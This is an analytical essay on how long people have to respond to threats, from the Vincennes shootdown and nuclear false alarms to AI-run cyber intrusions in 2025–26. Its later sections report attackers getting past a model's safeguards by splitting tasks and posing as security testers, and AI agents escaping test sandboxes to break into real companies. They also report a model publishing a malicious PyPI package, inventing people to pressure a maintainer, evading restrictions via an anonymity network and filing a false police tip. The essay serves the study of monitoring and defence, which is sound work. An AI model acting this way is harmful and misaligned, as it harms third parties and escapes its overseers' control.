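The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with military aircraft. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), 7 minutes and 8 seconds passed between the ship's first radar contact and the missile's impact. Captain Will Rogers became aware of a possible threat about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He had told his superior he would fire at 20 nautical miles, but he waited until the plane was about 10 nautical miles away. A general who reviewed the case put the actual decision time at under a minute.

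The crew made two serious misreadings. The first was of the radio signal with which an aircraft identifies itself. The airliner sent only a civilian code, but an operator reported a military one that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had selected the airliner on his screen, but for almost 90 seconds his equipment kept receiving signals from the area around the airport. The investigators thought he had probably picked up a military plane on the ground there.

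The second was the altitude. The airliner climbed steadily to 13,500 feet and the ship's computers recorded this correctly, but in the last half-minute or so before the decision a crew member reported that the plane was descending, as if to attack. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress who is convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new data to fit it. The officer advising Rogers could have checked the altitude on his console, but he relied on the men reporting to him.

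Weaker evidence also wrongly suggested that the aircraft was hostile. The flight was 27 minutes late and flew three to four miles from the centre of its 20-mile-wide air corridor. The pilot also did not respond to repeated warnings, but the U.S. Naval Institute doubts that he heard them, because he was probably listening to air traffic control. Only one transmission, 40 seconds before the launch, was clear enough for him to have recognised that it was meant for him. One officer on the Vincennes called out that this might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it.

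If the Vincennes had waited, the plane would have been overhead in about a minute and a half at its final speed. That was enough time to check the altitude and ask for the identification code again, and perhaps to see the climb continue. But if it had been a fighter with the missiles Rogers feared, which had a range of up to 13 miles, it could already have fired. USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, had no more time than the Vincennes. Two of its crew identified the aircraft as a flight carrying pilgrims, and its captain judged that it was no threat to his own ship. The comparison is imperfect because the Sides was not in a gunfight and the plane was not heading straight for it. Still, a second crew reached the right answer within the same few minutes, which suggests that an independent check could have helped as much as a longer wait.

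The American military's investigation into its own conduct recommended no punishment, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Rogers had no other prudent course. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged on the ABC programme *Nightline* that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters. Some of the time pressure therefore came from the decision to pursue gunboats so close to an airport.

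### The nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979 screens at NORAD and other command centres showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Software that simulated an attack had somehow fed into the live warning system. The display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but officers noticed within a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting no attack, according to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter, which is attached to Odom's White House memorandum *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). They judged the alarm false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes until NORAD was confident.

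By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off. Brown wrote that nobody had raised the alert level of the nuclear forces, though Kimball (2019) of the Arms Control Association writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert.

Whether six minutes is fast enough depends on where the missiles come from. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, puts the warning from satellites at 25 to 30 minutes for missiles launched from Soviet territory. For missiles from a submarine off the American coast, a 1960s radar system gave the president only three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The six-minute check in November 1979 would have left time to spare if the missiles had come from Soviet territory, but could have used up all the available time if they had come from a submarine.

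A smaller alarm five weeks earlier, on 3 October according to the National Security Archive, had been of the second kind. A radar in Oregon misidentified an object falling from space as a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, then a military aide at the White House, later said he had wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*.

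The Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes a secret American review, which later concluded that Washington might inadvertently have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" that year. Shortly after midnight, satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. After about five minutes, Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Ground radars showed nothing, but they could detect missiles only late in their flight. Petrov later put his confidence at about fifty-fifty, and he told the BBC in 2013 that he didn't know he was right until 23 minutes had passed. The satellites had probably registered sunlight reflected from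 high clouds as rocket exhaust.

The American officers could check their display against sensors that would already have detected a real attack. Petrov had no such check, so he had to guess early or wait until most of the warning time had passed.

By 1979, the United States had added an option to its war plan to launch missiles while an attack was still on its way. Odom objected that year, in a memorandum later published by the National Security Archive (2019), that the warning systems were not reliable enough for this and that the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos". Retaliation does not stop missiles already in flight, so waiting for certainty directly causes few additional deaths. But the attack may destroy American missiles still on the ground, and supporters of a quick launch argue that an enemy who expects to destroy them has more reason to attack.

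Between October 1979 and June 1980 the American system produced at least five false alarms, including two that the Pentagon blamed on a 46-cent computer chip. Brown told Carter to expect more and trusted people to catch them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* argues that errors may one day coincide and lead the people in charge, with only minutes to judge, to believe a false alarm. Officers caught all of these alarms, but their record cannot rule this out, because none of the alarms came during an acute crisis between the two countries.

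### A missile approaching a ship

Missiles fired at ships leave less time than any of these cases. Crowe noted in 1988 that Iran's Silkworm missiles could reach a ship in the Strait of Hormuz in "a matter of seconds". A missile that flies just above the waves is also hidden by the curve of the Earth for most of its flight. A radar at height h₁ can see a missile at height h₂, both in metres, from a distance of about

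d = 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres.

A radar at a height of 20 metres can detect a missile flying at five metres from at most 28 kilometres away. A missile just below the speed of sound covers that distance in about a minute and a half, and the crew has to detect, identify and hit it within that time.

Crews in the Red Sea had even less time to decide after the Houthi movement in Yemen began attacking ships in late 2023. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American naval forces in the region, told CBS's *60 Minutes* in February 2024 that crews had 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot at a ballistic missile. CNN reported that on 30 January 2024 a cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it. A missile flying just under the speed of sound covers a mile in about five seconds.

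Nobody can consult a superior in five seconds, so the authorisation has to come beforehand. Once the crew has put the Phalanx gun into automatic mode, it can find, track and fire at a target without a person choosing it. The captain decides when the danger justifies this. This resembles the standing permission that Schwartau recommended to companies. The gun's short range limits the harm from a mistake. The Vincennes fired missiles with a much longer range, and the investigators warned that naval weapons could often react faster than sensors could identify a target.

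On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistakenly shot down an American fighter flying from the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived.

### When waiting is worth the risk

Delay can be justified because most alarms may be false even when a crew rarely misjudges an aircraft. Suppose that about one in a thousand aircraft approaching a ship is an attacker, and that the crew recognises every attacker but also raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless aircraft. For every 1,000 harmless aircraft and one attacker, the crew would raise ten false alarms and one true one.

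Now suppose that every false alarm concerns an airliner with 290 people on board, and that firing always destroys the target. Waiting another minute reveals half of the false alarms but lets half of the real attackers hit the ship. If such a hit kills 37 sailors, the expected deaths per alarm are

- firing at once: 10/11 × 290 ≈ 264;
- waiting: 10/11 × ½ × 290 + 1/11 × ½ × 37 ≈ 134.

Waiting roughly halves the deaths. In a battle, however, half of the alarms might be real and a hit might kill 400 people, about the whole crew of a cruiser. Firing at once then causes 145 expected deaths per alarm, compared with 173 for waiting. These inputs are invented, except for the 290 passengers and the death toll of 37 sailors from the 1987 attack on USS Stark. The better choice depends mainly on the share of alarms that are false, which a crew in its first battle can hardly know.

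There was some evidence about this share in 1988. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Iranian military planes accounted for 125 of the challenges and commercial flights for only two, so Rogers had reason to expect a military aircraft. But apparently none of the challenged planes was attacking, and the Iranian air force's last confirmed attack on shipping had been in February.

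### Flash wars

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, warns that a "flash war" could result if both sides hand such decisions to machines. The term comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another's sales and the American stock market lost nearly a tenth of its value, then recovered most of it, within about half an hour.

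Scharre argues that if one side's weapons react in milliseconds, the other side can't wait for a person to decide, so both hand the decision to software. Each keeps its software secret, so nobody can test in advance how the two systems will behave together. One system may mistake a patrol or a malfunction for an attack and respond, the other then responds to that, and people would find out after several rounds. In the flash crash, an automatic five-second pause in one important market helped to stop the fall, and regulators later added more circuit breakers. Enemies in a war have no shared authority that could pause the fighting, so Scharre wants to keep people in the decision as a brake, even if that makes it somewhat slower.

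The comparison works better for computer attacks, which can follow one another almost as fast as trades, than for ships and aircraft. Ships and aircraft have to travel and eventually run out of missiles, which gives commanders time to intervene. But a few seconds of mistaken fire could still start a war that people then continue deliberately.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describes a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia. The players directed the United States and its allies on one side and China and North Korea on the other. Many of their forces were uncrewed, and the players could choose how much autonomy to give them. Some players gave systems more autonomy to show resolve, much as a government might move troops to a border. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to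 escalation that the players had not intended. The researchers also concluded that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones, since an attacker who kills soldiers has to expect a stronger reaction.

This is modest evidence. The researchers called their study exploratory, and a single game cannot show how often such escalation would occur. The players faced imagined machines that followed the designers' rules, and nobody's life was at stake. But the game does show how Scharre's scenario could begin without a malfunction, with leaders deliberately giving up control to look determined.

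People who defend fast decisions can cite the attack on the Stark. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft approached the frigate in the Persian Gulf. The crew tracked it and sent radio warnings but did not fire, and two missiles killed 37 sailors. The Navy then revised its rules to stress that captains did not have to wait to be shot at before responding. Rogers was applying the revised rules when he fired less than fourteen months later, and the investigators listed the Stark among the reasons he did so.

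## Intrusions run by AI agents, 2025 to 2026: minutes inside a network

A worm follows fixed instructions, but most criminals and spies who break into a particular network decide each step themselves. Since 2025, some have handed much of this work to AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human direction at each step. Such an attack has a specific victim who can be warned, and often involves a server or bank account that the police can seize. If institutions have enough time to act, they therefore have more ways to respond than they had against Slammer.

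An intrusion usually goes through five stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker looks for computers that the target exposes to the internet, and for weaknesses in them.
2. Initial access: the attacker gets into one computer or account, for example with a stolen password, a deceptive email or an unpatched flaw.
3. Privilege escalation: the attacker searches that computer for passwords or keys that carry more rights, ideally an administrator's.
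4. Lateral movement: the attacker uses them to enter other computers on the network.
5. The goal itself: the attacker copies data, encrypts it for ransom, or stays hidden and spies.

Criminals seek administrator accounts because a criminal who controls one can encrypt the whole network at once and demand a much larger ransom. Criminals automated much of the reconnaissance and initial access long ago. In his September 2026 MalwareTech article on machine speed, Hutchins writes that people still do most of the privilege escalation and lateral movement.

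### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November it disclosed a larger case, which it called the first reported espionage campaign run mostly by AI and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few. They evaded the model's safeguards by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks and telling the model that it worked for a security firm doing authorised tests.

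Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The agent mapped the targets' networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords, moved between computers and sorted the stolen data by value. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack, such as whether to go from scanning to breaking in. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person then reviewed the result and approved the next step in two to ten minutes, a speed few public bodies could match.

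The percentage is Anthropic's own estimate from its records, and some outside researchers complained that the company published no technical traces that others could check. The agent also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check what it told them.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and passed information to the authorities. A company needs no warrant to close accounts on its own service, so Anthropic spent most of the ten days working out how far the campaign reached. The campaign's starting date is not public, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took, but the attackers had already got into some of their targets by the time Anthropic noticed.

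This kind of detection works only when attackers use a model that runs on its developer's computers. If they download a model and run it themselves, no company can see the requests or ban the account. Downloadable models are only a little weaker. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that they lagged the best models by 6 to 10 months in its 2025 cyber tests and by less in early 2026. It cautioned that these results did not predict whether downloadable models would repeat the larger jumps that the best models made afterwards.

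### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

Officials expected a wave of AI-run attacks for some months before they saw one. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that on 3 November 2026 software makers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, but experts had observed no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later Britain's NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Both statements may be right, since criminals can use AI in a larger share of their attacks without exploiting more flaws overall.

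In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found attackers taking programs that security testers built for authorised break-ins and running them with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little. But every weakness they had exploited was already known, and ordinary precautions would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The tools also generate a lot of network activity and are easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier.

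Attackers apparently used ARTEX, the most prominent of these tools, against the European Commission. Staff detected the first signs on 22 October 2026, and the Commission confirmed the attack 28 days later, after POLITICO had reported it. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation services were disrupted for more than ten days. Some of the disruption may have resulted from the defence, because the Commission had taken several services offline as a precaution. A spokesman called the attack an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but named neither the tool nor a motive, and knew of no ransom demand. The EU had not previously reported an attack with an AI tool, according to the Associated Press story in Deccan Chronicle, *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms*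 (2026).

None of this cleanly measures how fast an AI-run intrusion is. The Commission has not published when the attackers first got in or how quickly they moved. The usual evidence for speed is a statistic about criminals in general.

### Breakout time

*Breakout time* is the time an intruder takes to move from the first computer entered to others in the same network. The American security company CrowdStrike publishes an average every year, and CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* gives the latest one, for 2025, as 29 minutes. With the figures from the company's earlier annual reports, the series looks like this:

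| Year | Average breakout time | Change | Fastest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 minutes | | |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | −14% | |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | −26% | 2 min 7 s |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | −23% | 51 s |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | −40% | 27 s |

(CrowdStrike advertises the last step as a 65% increase in speed. That is the same thing, because 48/29 ≈ 1.65.)

The average covers intrusions by financially motivated criminals and leaves out spies, who often have reasons to go slowly. It comes from one company's observations, mainly of its paying customers' computers. It also includes only intruders who got past the first computer, since those stopped there have no breakout time. CrowdStrike sells fast automated detection, which a falling average makes more attractive. Still, *Speed Wins When Identity Fails* (Feminella and Keyes, 2026), the annual report of its competitor ReliaQuest, gives a similar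 2025 average of 34 minutes, based on ReliaQuest's own incidents. The fastest case in that report took four minutes, compared with 27 seconds in CrowdStrike's data, so the extremes depend heavily on which company's customers are counted.

The series does not isolate the effect of AI. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) records an 89% increase in attacks by groups that use AI, but that figure does not measure how fast those groups moved. At least part of the trend has a simpler explanation. Feminella and Keyes found that in 47% of incidents the attackers had a high-privilege account from the beginning, so they could skip privilege escalation. Skipping that step saves time whether or not the attackers use an AI agent.

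Hutchins points out that breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. This is true, but the evidence is a single drop, from 2021 to 2022, which was the smallest in the series. The fall steepened afterwards, most of all in 2025, when agents became useful. Five annual averages can't show whether AI had begun to contribute or criminals had simply got better at buying passwords, since one would expect the same pattern from either.

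The 29 minutes cover only the time until the intruder reaches a second computer. The victim can still prevent the theft or encryption of data at that point, but has to clean more machines and reset more passwords. Sophos, another security company, reported in 2025 that in the cases its teams had handled, the median time from the start of an attack to the theft of data was about three days. The typical victim therefore had time to prevent the theft, but detected the attack only about three hours after the data was taken. The fastest attacks leave much less time. In one 2025 intrusion in CrowdStrike's report, the attacker began copying data out within four minutes.

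In an exercise that fits the same pattern, testers from the American cybersecurity agency CISA broke into two organisations that run critical infrastructure and gained network-wide control in both. One security team detected and contained the first entry, and the other detected nothing, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). A faster police response would hardly have helped the second organisation, because it did not know there was an intrusion to report.

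### The AI Security Institute's test networks

AISI measures what models can do without human help by giving them tools and a goal in simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company, and taking it over requires 32 steps. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, vulnerable company systems on its own once it had access to the network. A newer version finished the range in six of ten attempts and also got through a simulated industrial control system in three of ten, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

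These targets were easy because they had no defensive software or active defenders, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The institute therefore spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The designers of The Last Ones had planted a route for the attacker to find, but *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute's technical report, stresses that Zero Energy has no planted route.

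The cyber range described in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) imitates a company that does sensitive research, with separately administered networks for the office, systems management and research. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on the computers watches for suspicious programs. The model started on a computer connected to the company's network, but without a password for that network. It had to obtain the scrambled form of the chief administrator's password in the research network, which is enough to take control of that network.

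| Model | Range | Successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | not given | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The three models in the Zero Energy rows are OpenAI's. AISI called the results a rapid advance since April in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). On the same day, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), addressed to every organisation, not just the likeliest targets.

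Several features of the test helped the models. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, so an ordinary user would not get the same behaviour. A misconfigured router let the models pose as a machine inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, unlike most company networks today.

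The most important omission for response times is that the network had no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and remove the intruder, although its protective software could block things automatically. The 15.4 hours are therefore the time an attack takes when no team intervenes. A competent team that reads its alerts can do a great deal in 15 hours, and even in five, but it is unknown whether it would have received a clear alert in time.

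### Hutchins's case against "machine speed"

Hutchins rejects security companies' claims that AI has made attacks much faster and that only AI can now stop them. Besides the worms, his examples of earlier automation include Emotet, a criminal network of infected computers that, without generative AI, stole its victims' email and replied to their unanswered messages with malware attached. Emotet had infected 1.6 million systems by January 2021.

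He adds that language models are a slow form of automation. By his figures, the leading models process between 30 and 400 tokens (pieces of words) a second, so reading an article as long as his takes one between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes. Ordinary malware does its work in a fraction of that time. In his experience, most criminals also don't want to experiment. They rent ready-made malware, stolen logins and spam services from other criminals, which he considers cheaper and better than anything they could build with AI.

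He criticises defenders for how slowly they act after the alarm. A security team has to check the alert, declare an incident and then persuade other departments to disconnect machines and change passwords, which takes days at many organisations. If that last step takes 30 minutes and the attacker needs 29, an AI system that assesses the alert in a millisecond would not stop the attack in time. The halved-authorisation row of the hospital table shows the same problem, and here people waste their money on detection.

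Hutchins would rather use defenses that depend less on someone responding to an alarm. Windows has a feature called Credential Guard that keeps the login secrets intruders look for in a separate, protected part of the computer. Another feature gives every machine its own administrator password, so that one stolen password doesn't open them all. Most office computers never need to connect to one another, and a firewall can block those connections. For the kinds of alerts that are almost never false, he wants software to disconnect the computer and lock the account immediately, without waiting for a person to approve it.

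Events since September have made some of Hutchins's arguments out of date. He emphasised that Mythos Preview failed seven times out of ten on a network without defences, and estimated that each success cost $8,000 to $42,000, for which a criminal could hire several people. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed on a much harder network, and its median cost was $168, roughly 50 to 250 times lower. He also wrote that AI only automates well-documented techniques. In Zero Energy, the models devised experiments, built or repaired their own tools and found new ways around the obstacles. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. Hutchins's claim that attackers were not adopting AI on any scale may have been right when he made it, but by late November the NCSC was reporting incidents in several sectors.

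Other parts of his case hold up well. The models were slow. Even the fastest run took more than ten times the average criminal's breakout time, though the network was far better defended than those most criminals face. The attacks the NCSC sees in practice still use old weaknesses, and the Zero Energy result doesn't make it easier for a company to get from an alert to a disconnected machine.

The evidence on hardening is mixed. Zero Energy followed many of the practices that Hutchins recommends, and the models still got through. But the institute had to switch off Credential Guard, one of his main recommendations, for technical reasons. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation on real software and hardware, found that the model solved 39% of the challenges classed as hard and none in the top class, "Elite". It seems that hardening no longer keeps the best models out for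 good but still delays them by hours. In Schwartau's terms, it raises P, which only helps an organisation whose D + R is smaller than P. After December, hardening looks more like a way to give a reaction time to work than the alternative to fast reaction that Hutchins presents.

### Why defenders automate less

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet leave an AI agent to work by itself, even if attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacking agent gets a clear signal of whether an exploit has worked, but a defending agent often cannot tell whether it has succeeded, because a quiet network may be safe or may contain an unnoticed intruder.

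Errors also have different consequences for attackers and defenders. An attacker can usually retry a failed attack. A defender acts on live systems that the organisation depends on, so a bad patch or firewall rule may cause the outage the attacker wanted. Chismon concludes that a human has to weigh each action and answer for it. Hutchins, who disagrees with much of the industry about AI, similarly says that a defending system has more data to process and has to take account of false alarms, the availability of services and the law.

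Failed attempts carry a risk for the attacker, since each one may set off an alarm and current tools are noisy. This helps defenders only where somebody acts on alarms, and AISI's ranges, where the models did so well, had no penalty for setting them off.

Chismon does not want defenders to give up on automation. He proposes judging each automatic action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Some simple arithmetic shows how much this can matter. If a successful attack costs L, a needless disconnection costs c, and disconnecting reliably stops the attack, then it pays to disconnect whenever the probability p that the alarm is real satisfies

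p × L > c, or p > c / L.

Suppose an attack would cost $2 million. Cutting off one employee's laptop by mistake costs perhaps $100 in lost work, so software should do it even if only one alarm in 20,000 is real. Cutting off a hospital's patient records might cost $200,000, so the alarm should be at least 10% likely to be real. These figures are invented, and no hospital can price a delayed operation so neatly, but they suggest why Hutchins can be right about laptops and Chismon about central systems. They also show where a company can give software permission in advance, as naval captains do with the Phalanx gun, and where someone has to be awake to decide.

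### What police can do in 29 minutes and afterwards

Police can use very few of the powers unique to them within 29 minutes. To shut down the attacker's server, an officer first has to find out where it is and who owns it. Then a judge has to approve the seizure, and if the server is in another country, that country's authorities have to agree. Even if the judge can be reached by telephone, half an hour is too short unless the police were already investigating the same group. Seizing the server might not help, since an intruder with a working password can log in again from somewhere else.

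A warning is more realistic. Since 2023 CISA has run a scheme that collects tips from researchers and companies about intrusions that look like preparations for ransomware, and its staff then call the victim. It sent more than 1,200 such warnings in 2023. The warning has to arrive between first entry and encryption, a gap CISA puts at hours to days, so the scheme can help the typical victim but will miss the fastest attacks. An AI system that noticed an intrusion at somebody else's hospital could send a tip directly to such a scheme.

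Police can do more after the 29 minutes have passed, most clearly by helping to freeze stolen money. The FBI has a team that asks banks to freeze fraudulent transfers, and for transfers abroad it asks victims to report within 72 hours. In 2023 the team acted on about 3,000 cases and froze $538 million of $758 million, or 71%. Most of these were frauds that tricked a company into paying the wrong account, and far fewer involved ransomware. The threat window in these cases lasts until the thieves move the money out of reach, which often takes days.

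Ransom payments in cryptocurrency can stay traceable for longer. Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the American east coast, paid criminals 75 bitcoin on 8 May 2021. The Justice Department seized 63.7 of them on 7 June, 30 days later, after investigators had followed the payment through the public ledger and obtained the key to the account that held it. The seizure came far too late to keep the pipeline running, and the bitcoin had lost more than a third of its value by then.

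Police can also act against the group behind many intrusions, in which case they have as long as the group stays in business. In July 2022 the FBI got into the systems of a ransomware group called Hive and stayed there secretly for about seven months. It gave decryption keys to more than 300 organisations while they were under attack, which it estimated saved victims $130 million in ransoms. In January 2023 the FBI and German and Dutch police seized Hive's servers. Because agents already had access, they could help new victims within the threat window, which they could not have done if they had applied for a warrant only after an alert.

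Such successes do not always last. Police in eight countries took over Emotet's servers in January 2021 after an investigation of about two years, and the malware was back by November. Even when an AI agent runs on a downloaded model, police can still target the computers it runs on and the way its owner collects the ransom. They have fewer options against espionage, because there is no payment to trace, the spies have usually copied the files elsewhere before anyone seizes a server, and a government rarely hands over its own intelligence officers for trial.

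## AI models that reached outside systems during tests in 2026: weeks to notice, seconds to stop

In 2026 several AI developers found that their own models had broken into real companies during safety tests, although nobody had meant them to. A developer should be better placed than any other organisation to respond quickly to its own AI agent, because the agent runs on computers that the developer or its partner controls, it leaves a full record of what it does, and the developer can switch it off without asking anyone.

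OpenAI made the first disclosure on 21 July, reporting that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Anthropic began to search its own test records two days later and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

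Anthropic's cases all came from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the exercises, had left the connection open, and three Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. One model extracted login details and got into a database of customer records. Another published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. One of the computers that installed the package leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's systems. The third model stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real.

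Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Other developers had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Meta and Google both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems.

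These are the dates for the Anthropic cases, for a test at AISI and for a false tip to the police in Philadelphia:

| Model and setting | Acted (2026) | Noticed | Those affected told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's test | January | August | by 9 September | 9 September |
| Three Claude models, Anthropic's tests | from April | 23–24 July | from 27 July | 30 July |
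| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI's test | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub by 4 August | 4 August |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Philadelphia tip | 18 July | by 7 October | 7 October | 9 October |

### Twelve weeks to notice a day's work

The earliest of the break-ins that Anthropic reported in July happened in April. Anthropic identified them on 24 July, so detection took between 85 and 114 days. Detecting the January incident took at least six months. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review, before it had confirmed the incidents, and contacted the three organisations the following Monday. Even if detection took only 85 days, that was about 99% of the time between the first break-in and the halt.

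By then the runs had already ended, each after 10 to 34 hours of active work. According to SecurityWeek, the January session ended only when the model had used up its computing budget.

Anthropic's records had contained the evidence all along, but nobody had checked them for such incidents until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. Anthropic found its own cases three days after that disclosure. The first two affected organisations it reached had noticed nothing. The first search covered 141,006 runs but left out the set of records that contained the January incident. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case as serious as the four.

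The delay may well have allowed the later incidents. All four happened in exercises from the same partner, and each time a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open. If someone had noticed the problem in January, Anthropic could have fixed it before April.

In the PyPI case, a live monitor would have had plenty of time to step in before Claude Mythos 5 published its package. The model took 1,881 actions in that run. It had decided to publish the package by about action 69 and did so around action 1,400, after long difficulty opening the accounts it needed. If all the actions took about the same time, the preparation lasted between seven and 24 hours. There was far less time after publication. PyPI's security system automatically removed the package within about an hour, but 15 computers had already run it.

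Anthropic has since tested its monitors on these incidents, and the new live monitors caught them reliably. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A different monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the PyPI case because that reasoning led it to classify the surroundings as simulated. Catching known incidents is weak evidence that the monitors would catch new kinds, but a live monitor at least checks for problems while somebody can still prevent them.

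### Three days at the AI Security Institute

AISI noticed its own incident much sooner. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions outside the exercise, in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also notes. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

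The activity began on Saturday 25 July. On Tuesday morning, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The test team started reading the agent's records within minutes, and within an hour of the alert AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. Detection therefore took up to three days, while authorising and carrying out the shutdown took at most an hour in total.

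Three days is much better than three months, and ordinary monitoring of outgoing traffic was enough to achieve that. But the agent triggered the alert by using the anonymity network to get around restrictions on GitHub, the website that hosted the project. The alert might have come later if the agent had found another way. AISI acknowledged that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time, and it is now adding some.

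### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, think up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about one of the cases, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

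The police first learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, a date that CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* confirms. They then found it in the site's records, labelled as spam and never forwarded to them. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports their complaint that they had heard nothing for months. Some press accounts put the delay at two months, but 18 July to 7 October is 81 days, including the time Anthropic took both to notice the incident and to report it.

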